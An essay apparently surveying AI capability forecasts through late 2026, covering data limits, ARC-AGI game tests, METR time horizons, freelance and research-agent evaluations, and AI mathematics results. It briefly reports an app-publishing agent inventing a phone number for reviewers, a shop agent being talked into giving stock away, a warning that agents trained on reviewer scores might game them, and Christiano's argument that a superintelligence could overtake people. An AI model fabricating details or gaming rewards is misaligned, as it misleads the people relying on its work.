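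The evidence is stronger for filtering than for synthesis. Patel and Han did not examine whether synthetic text can enlarge a dataset without making models worse. They see no particular reason why it can't, but warn that if synthetic text has limited benefits, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because developers can only filter the same internet so many times. Filtering may also help large models less than small ones, since large models have room to store useful material along with low-quality text.

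Patel's reply explains how AI could keep improving at prediction, reasoning and programming inside a data centre. But better filtering of web pages cannot recover what nobody wrote down about how people run a factory or close a sale. To fill that gap, Patel relies on the claim that better learning methods are general even when researchers develop them on narrow tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models are now useful in many other fields. If that pattern continues, progress on tasks that can be checked inside a data centre will produce systems that learn other tasks quickly.

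### Learning after release

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept much of what Reed says. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits and that AI will increasingly have to learn from the results of its own actions. They imagine agents that learn continuously for months or years, with rewards that come from measurements of the world instead of a human judge's opinion. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

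Silver and Sutton differ from Reed mainly over how slowly AI has to gain experience. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A computer can generate that kind of experience as fast as it can run, but each night of sleep data takes a night to collect.

AI can make up for slow experience by running many copies at once. A person who works 250 days a year for 40 years works 10,000 days, which gives them about a 1% chance of meeting a situation that arises once in a million working days. Together, a million copies of an AI would meet it about once a day. If the developer could combine what the copies learned, each would soon know what to do, and rare situations would be a smaller problem for AI than they are for people.

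Patel expected this kind of pooled continual learning to drive most improvement once AI reached human level. The researcher Beren Millidge suggested a version in which agents would do different jobs and the developer would regularly train a central model on what they had learned. Patel also expected diminishing returns. A thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their first assignments, the next thousand would learn less, and the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning could take another 5 to 10 years, but he has since shortened that estimate. Pooling also requires customers to let a developer learn from their confidential work, and Reed expects firms with valuable data to demand a lot in return.

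Reed's conclusion holds even if AIs pool what they learn, because they would still have to go out and work. But pooling could make that process less laborious than he suggests. If a few months of work by many copies were enough, the need for real experience would barely slow progress.

A bolder reply is that AI could become dangerous or dominant before any of this happens. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. He expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it could leave the data centre without practice in most jobs and still overtake people soon afterwards. This replies to Reed's claim that sample efficiency is worthless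 without data. The system starts getting data as soon as it acts, and its sample efficiency then determines how fast it improves.

Reed compares an AI system with no experience outside the data centre to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He prepares for weeks, and his plans fail within minutes. But losing the first game would not delay a player much if he won the second. Reed's argument implies a long delay only if AI needs many more attempts than people do, or if each attempt is slow and the developer cannot run many in parallel.

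Researchers can measure how many attempts a system needs to learn a task. Patel suggests giving it a video game it has never seen, because people master new games quickly and current AI systems do not.

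## Tests with unfamiliar games and easy questions

Researchers have built tests much like the one Patel suggests, and the best AI systems now pass some of them. It is hard to tell whether a system has learned something new or is recalling its training, because the training text is so extensive that it includes something similar to almost any ordinary question.

### Intelligence as learning speed

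In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

(skill reached × novelty of the task) ÷ (built-in knowledge + practice).

If two chess programs play equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other a hundred million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Developers can't raise the score much by paying for more practice, because practice also counts against the system.

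Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, closed shapes might turn yellow while open shapes stay empty. The puzzles require no language, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and simple physics. Each has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.

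AI did badly on these puzzles for years. In 2020, the best of 913 competing teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. In 2024, a system reached 53.5% by adjusting its model's parameters during the test, a method called test-time training. OpenAI's reasoning models soon made further progress.

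Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules and takes people about five minutes. The winning entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the puzzles for $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85%, and the best, Yi-Chia Chen's, reached 91.25%. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours. Several copies of a language model wrote small programs to solve each puzzle and tested them, and another copy revised the answers.

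### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

The designers avoided similarities to existing games. They also treated two of their own games as too alike if one program could solve both in half the length of two separate programs. To rule out lucky wins, they checked that random play of up to a million moves never got past the later levels. Human testers solved every game, usually within minutes, though not necessarily every tester solved every game.

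The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so the credit for a completed level is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

whenever the AI needs more moves than the human baseline. Using twice as many moves earns 25% of the credit, and using ten times as many earns 1%.

Leading models scored below 1% in March. With this formula, a model could score that low by wasting moves as well as by failing to finish. Some of the difficulty was visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the games in short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level. People had been more efficient than models on the original games, but the paper did not find that advantage on the text versions. The text versions lost some of the spatial logic, but the model could evidently work out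 unfamiliar rules when it didn't have to see the game on a grid.

By July, the best score on the hidden games was still 7.78%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one setup and 62.7% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in a logical shorthand and used them to plan.

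The best scores in the table come from ARC Prize's results for November 2026.

| Test | Released | Time a person needs | Early AI score | Best general model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 30 seconds | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 5 minutes | 24% (2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | usually a few minutes | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% |

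AI can therefore learn small, turn-based games in as few moves as people, or fewer. Patel's version of the test is harder, because commercial video games can last for dozens of hours and often require quick reactions. Many are also too well known to be a fair test of learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a game with many published guides, before it did poorly on ARC-AGI-3.

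### How much the surrounding software matters

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% and lowered the cost from about $475 to about $340 a game, or $18,817 for all 55 games.

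The newest models show the same pattern. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%.

Between July and September, the score with the standard harness rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many reports exaggerated this progress by comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's 99.9% from the adapter.

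Testing with the adapter is arguably fairer. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work much of it out again. The settings also help with any long task, so they don't give the model hints about the games.

Other harnesses supply more of the method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Anthropic's models scored about 99% on the 25 public games without changes to their parameters. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In these cases people designed part of the learning process, but they only had to do so once for all the games.

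These results weaken the argument that progress will be slow because current models lack continual learning. In a short game, saved reasoning and written notes make up for that lack. Frieder's agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Notes may work less well in a job where experience builds up over years and much of it is hard to put into words.

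### Learning or prior practice?

High scores on the older puzzles may partly reflect targeted training. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used 3 for green and 6 for magenta in its reasoning, as ARC-AGI files do. The prompt had neither named the test nor explained which number stood for which colour, so the model had evidently been trained on such data.

A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden test puzzle will resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not developers intended it.

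Smaller models provide further evidence that a system can get better at ARC's puzzles without becoming more intelligent in general. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. If the puzzles measured a general ability to learn, we would expect such a model to do better at simple games. The harness or the greater length of the games may explain some of the gap. But Faisal also mentions a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, beating the 2025 winner, which had about 50 times as many parameters.

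Practice could explain some of the success on ARC-AGI-3 too, since developers could study the public games and build thousands like them. Even without the hidden games' solutions, they could train a model to explore well by trying each key, watching what moves and testing a guess. This skill could help in other unfamiliar settings, but we would need to test models in very different settings to find out how much.

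The efficiency score also leaves out much of what Chollet's definition includes. It counts moves in the game, but not the model's reasoning or the enormous amount of experience it gained in training. A model can therefore match people on ARC-AGI-3 while being far less intelligent by Chollet's formula. But for forecasting what AI will be able to do, the number of new attempts a trained system needs matters more than how much experience it was trained on, especially where attempts are slow or expensive.

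### How quickly the tests fell

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. Competitors passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 after 21 months, using limited hardware, and a commercial model reached the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. The designers choose tasks that current AI does poorly, so every new version begins with low scores. A low score at launch is therefore weak evidence of a lasting obstacle, and the speed of improvement afterwards is better evidence.

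In March 2026, the foundation argued that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers. It said machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce fundamental innovations were "still well outside our reach". Models have since solved the games with little feedback and no instructions, so the games now give that view much weaker support. But winning a game doesn't require inventing a new concept. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas.

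The tests' lifetimes are also shrinking partly because more effort goes into beating them. The 2026 competitions drew 8,466 teams, over nine times as many as in 2020, and AI companies now use the tests to showcase their work. An ability that nobody measures or offers prizes for may improve more slowly.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Another way to look for obstacles is to collect easy questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

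The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 correct when answering each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. Gemini 4 Carbon could answer a single question correctly four times in a row 93.8% of the time. If its failures on the four variants were independent, it would pass

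0.938⁴ ≈ 77%

of the groups, and it actually passed 80.5%. Models therefore rarely lacked the whole skill. When one of the better models failed a group, it usually had trouble with just one of the variants. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant, so the errors weren't just random slips.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly mistakes about positions, directions and the number of objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistent score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55% to 97.5%, but on vision questions only from 67% to 70%. Another 8% of wrong answers were the clearest cases of recall interfering with reading the question. In these, models fell back on something familiar, for example by giving the usual answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed a key detail.

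Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had got it wrong, so the exam shows which weaknesses exist but overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. But 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the questions had been collected and still made mistakes, so the weaknesses were not limited to the models used to choose the questions.

The selection of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues had four people try one question from each group, and dropped the group if fewer than three succeeded. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody tested whether people were consistent across the variants. If their errors were independent, someone with that success rate would get all four variants right only 68% of the time, even with a single try at each.

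People and models do make different mistakes. In the larger set from which these questions were selected, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. An employer who judged a model by its logic would overestimate how well it interprets images, which matters if the model will be used to inspect machine parts or read laboratory slides.

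These weaknesses are shrinking as well. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, fell 16.6 percentage points short of full consistency, and GPT-6.2 Astra reduced that gap to 7.6 points in November. On the vision questions, the consistent score rose from 74% to 90%.

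## Tests on long and loosely specified work

Puzzles and short games take minutes, and the player finds out whether it has won. Most paid work takes hours or weeks, and often nobody has written down what a good result would look like. Researchers test AI on such work mainly by measuring how long a task can be before AI usually fails, or by giving AI a real project and asking experts to judge the result.

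### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people between a few seconds and about eight hours. They paid skilled people to attempt the longer ones and used the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. They then ran each AI model several times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

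chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h and 20% of tasks four times as long as h.

The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, so a model may finish in ten minutes a task that takes a person two hours.

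The result also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes. METR's horizons are based on times closer to a newcomer's, so they overstate how much work an AI would save the experienced employee.

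### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than most jobs, so they tried to measure the difference. They listed 16 features that make work messy and gave each longer task one point for every feature it had. For example, a task scored a point if a mistake could not be undone, if the surroundings changed while the person worked, or if the instructions did not explain how the result would be judged.

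Each extra point of messiness lowered the models' success by about 8% compared with what would be expected from the task's length. But Kwa and colleagues found that success had risen at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This is evidence against the idea that AI improves only on clean problems, but the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored about 3 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They therefore compared fairly clean tasks with slightly messy ones, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

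### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

An employer usually wants work to succeed more often than half the time. Ord proposed a simple way to convert between success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, as a radioactive material halves with each half-life:

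chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An AI with a 24-hour horizon succeeds at half of 24-hour tasks and a quarter of 48-hour tasks. To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, we solve for t:

t = 24 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 7.7 hours

The same calculation gives about 21 minutes at 99% reliability and 2 minutes at 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability cuts the task length by about a factor of ten. If the horizon doubles every four months, an AI that can do 24-hour tasks with 50% reliability needs about two more years to do them with 99% reliability.

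Newer measurements do not fit this model well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, but Ord's formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%. The formula overshot by more for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, whereas the formula predicts 4 hours 40 minutes at 80%. METR soon lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours, but the formula would still predict almost 4 hours at 80%.

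These models fail at more short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, given how many long ones they complete. This may be because the risk of failure is highest near the start. An AI that has understood the problem and found a workable approach may be fairly unlikely to fail after that, especially if it can notice and correct its mistakes.

Another explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for an AI. A model may almost always succeed at one kind of four-hour task and almost always fail at another. In an extreme case, a model that failed at a quarter of tasks of every length would have no 80% horizon, even if it could finish some tasks that take people a month. The average failure rate would then be a poor guide to how the model would do at any particular job, and an employer would do better to find out which kinds of task it can do.

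*METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review. A model with a 24-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 4.4 hours if the ratio for GPT-5 held, or 1.7 hours if the ratio for Opus 4.6 held. Neither measurement supports a confident figure for 99%. If one task in 50 is faulty, no model can reach 99% on the test, however reliable it is.

### Why horizons have become harder to measure

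METR built its tests for weaker models. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to a progress report (METR, 2026). Once a model completes nearly all of those, a different result on one or two longer tasks can change its horizon a lot. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Within weeks, however, Opus 4.6 could complete nearly all of the new tasks too.

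Adding longer tasks is expensive. If METR wanted 20 new tasks of 100 hours each and paid three people to attempt each one, it would need 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one full-time employee. Some would also fail, leaving their tasks without a measured time. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the lengths of the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter. METR's original calculation treated each human time as exact and ignored failed human attempts. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all off by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, because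 an error that affects all models equally does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias that would affect the rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the test with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The tests of judgment on which models did badly were METR's first, so it has no earlier results from which to measure how fast judgment is improving.

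Limited access also makes testing difficult. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, and used five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Ten days is enough to run a fast AI on a long task, but it leaves little time for experts to examine the work or for testers to fix a faulty test and run it again. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary.

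### Passing a test and producing usable work

METR also checked whether code that passes a test is good enough to use. It asked four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench to review 296 AI-written repairs as if they were real submissions. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests, which is consistent with the figure Reed cites. Some of the rejected repairs were poorly written or did not follow the project's conventions, and others did not fully fix the problem or broke something else.

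The maintainers accepted only about two-thirds of the original human repairs, even though the projects had adopted all of them, and METR's estimate allows for this. The AI systems also had no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected repair and submit it again. The result therefore shows that an automatic score can overstate how much work is ready to use, but not that AI could not have produced acceptable code. The AI repairs also came from models released between 2024 and late 2025, and current models are better.

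The gap was much larger in the Remote Labor Index, a test that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. The median project had taken about 11 hours, and the mean was nearly 29. Each AI received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

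The best AI system in the first results, from October 2025, met this standard in 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, reached 3.75%. Almost half of the failures were poor-quality work, and about a third were incomplete, such as a video that was far too short. Some systems delivered files that would not open. These figures are a baseline from a year ago and don't measure what the models of December 2026 can do. METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at almost five hours, which shows that two measures from the same period can give very different impressions of what a model can do.

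The freelance projects differed from METR's tasks in content as well as length. Many of the projects required the AI to look at a drawing or listen to a recording and judge whether it was good, while METR's tasks consist mostly of text and code. The projects were less messy than most freelance work in one respect, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that required talking with the client.

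### An app, a shop and a compiler

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. A model may fail a task because a website requires proof that the user is human, even though the model could have done the rest of the job. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, therefore recommends tests in which researchers give an AI one long task in a real setting, help it past incidental obstacles, and read the record of what it did.

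In their own first test, an AI agent (a model that can use software and act over many steps) had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. It succeeded, with two errors. It forgot where it had stored the right login details, which a person had to sort out, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

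This was a real task with many unwritten details, so AI's success is not limited to simulations. But each step had a fairly clear outcome, since Apple either accepts or rejects an app, and thousands of developers have described the process online. An automatic test of the app would also miss an error like the invented phone number.

Kapoor and colleagues review ten other tests of this kind. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code. A compiler is a huge project, but its output is easy to check.

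In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. It had trouble with prices, priorities and customers who manipulated it. A later version reported a profit every week, yet journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away. The agent had become better at ordinary trade but could still be tricked, and a test with honest simulated customers would not have revealed that weakness.

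### Can agents answer an open research question?

Whether AI can do research on AI matters most to forecasts of very fast progress. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues tested this too. Most earlier tests gave agents a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. Others sent AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers accepted a few. But acceptance depends partly on chance. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers and found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

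In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, but not its methods or findings, and each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle.

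The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. They could search the web, delegate work to other agents, and ask AI reviewers for comments.

Both authors rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve of the collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

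The agents did the engineering without help, except for one software bug that people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The authors also found the agents' first ideas similar to their own, and each agent produced some minor findings that interested the authors.

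The agents went wrong mostly in how they pursued those ideas. They judged poorly when a question had been answered. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when those did not work, concluded that no such signal existed. Neither agent backtracked effectively. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

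The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better experiment. They also had little sense of how much time and money they had. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. Finally, they drifted from their instructions. Each paper ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject it without review.

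Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's own software for running agents. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the cause was not just one company's model or unsuitable agent software.

The AI reviewers' comments suggest a way to train agents to do better research. If a model can recognise bad research, developers could use its judgments as a reward. That would extend reinforcement learning to work that no simple program can score. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several reviewers, and an agent trained on reviewers' scores might learn to get high scores without doing better research.

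Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, or to cover research that calls for less originality. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself, which could have influenced the design. But they recruited collaborators who disagree with them and published much of the evidence, and the reviews were clear-cut.

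It is also uncertain how much this kind of research matters to AI progress. If developers can get most of their gains by improving measurable results, an agent could contribute without being able to write an original paper. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such agents to make AI more efficient, but doubt that this would lead to explosive progress.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

Agents do much better when each experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which is part of what researchers call taste. Its eight new tasks in AI research included selecting data for pretraining and protecting a model against malicious prompts. The model being tested only described experiments and drew conclusions. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so a model could not score higher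 by being a better programmer.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent but could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Everyone had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a model that reached it in 20 was twice as efficient.

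Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. Among the leading models, efficiency had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The final scores, measured against a weak starting solution, improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. The two results are compatible because experiments bring diminishing returns. If an expert raises a score from 0 to 90 in the first 20 hours and from 90 to 100 in the next 20, a model that reaches 100 after 20 hours is twice as efficient as the expert, but it may end at only 110. Progress in taste therefore looks explosive if one cares more about saving computing, but steady if one cares more about getting a better result.

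Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to check and gave quick feedback. Someone else had already picked the problem and decided how to measure success. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they did worst at this.

The models also differed, so progress over the summer could explain some of the contrast, but probably not most of it. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and its 2.3-fold lead over the best experts is about 1.2 doublings. On the recent trend, the leading models would have matched those experts roughly three and a half months earlier, around early June. Kirgis and colleagues were testing models from about that time. Models could evidently be close to expert level at choosing experiments for a fixed goal while still failing badly at research without one.

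### Is the gap closing?

AI is getting better at messy work. Agents can publish an app and run a small shop at a profit, neither of which they could do reliably in early 2025. But the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work can stay the same or widen while both improve.

Suppose the longest clean tasks AI can handle are ten times as long as the longest messy ones, and both lengths double every four months. Messy work then stays 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, behind. This constant gap delays progress on messy work but does not stop it. If the length for messy tasks doubles only every eight months, the ratio between the two lengths grows eightfold in two years, and forecasts based on clean tasks become steadily more misleading.

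The early messiness ratings support a constant gap, though only for mildly messy tasks. Figures from inside AI companies suggest a wider gap that is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at a doubling time of four months.

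Part of that difference may come from how people measured the tasks. The extrapolations convert a general capability score into a horizon, so they are not METR's direct measurements. Company staff also know their own code well, so they finish tasks faster than METR's contractors would, which makes the same work look shorter. Kwa and colleagues' factor of 5 to 18 could explain much of the difference at any one time, but not its growth.

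Nobody has measured a trend for very messy work, such as original research. METR's tests of judgment and the shadow evaluations each cover only one round of models. To find out whether the gap is closing, researchers would have to give successive models both kinds of work and have the same sort of experts grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but newer models have already overtaken all three.

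## Mathematics, a hard field where AI advanced quickly

Research mathematics is long, original and full of false starts, like the work that AI agents still do badly. In July 2025, AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said this obviously did not mean that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted.

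Litt's reason was that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought the obstacles were much the same as in many other jobs: keeping track of a lot of material at once, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that developers might soon overcome some or all of them. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

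### From contest problems to famous ones

In a later interview with Epoch AI, Litt said the hardest problems AI could solve were still about as hard as contest problems. He found models especially weak in number theory and algebraic geometry, where they mostly looked for a known result and added a step or two. He expected that within a year AI would settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had published and ideally spent at least a few hours on.

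In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. OpenAI published ten more proofs in August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and 706 results at once in October. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, and a few days later came AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem posed in the late 1970s.

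### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The rules of the Millennium Prize, which offers $1 million for each of seven problems, allow such a force.

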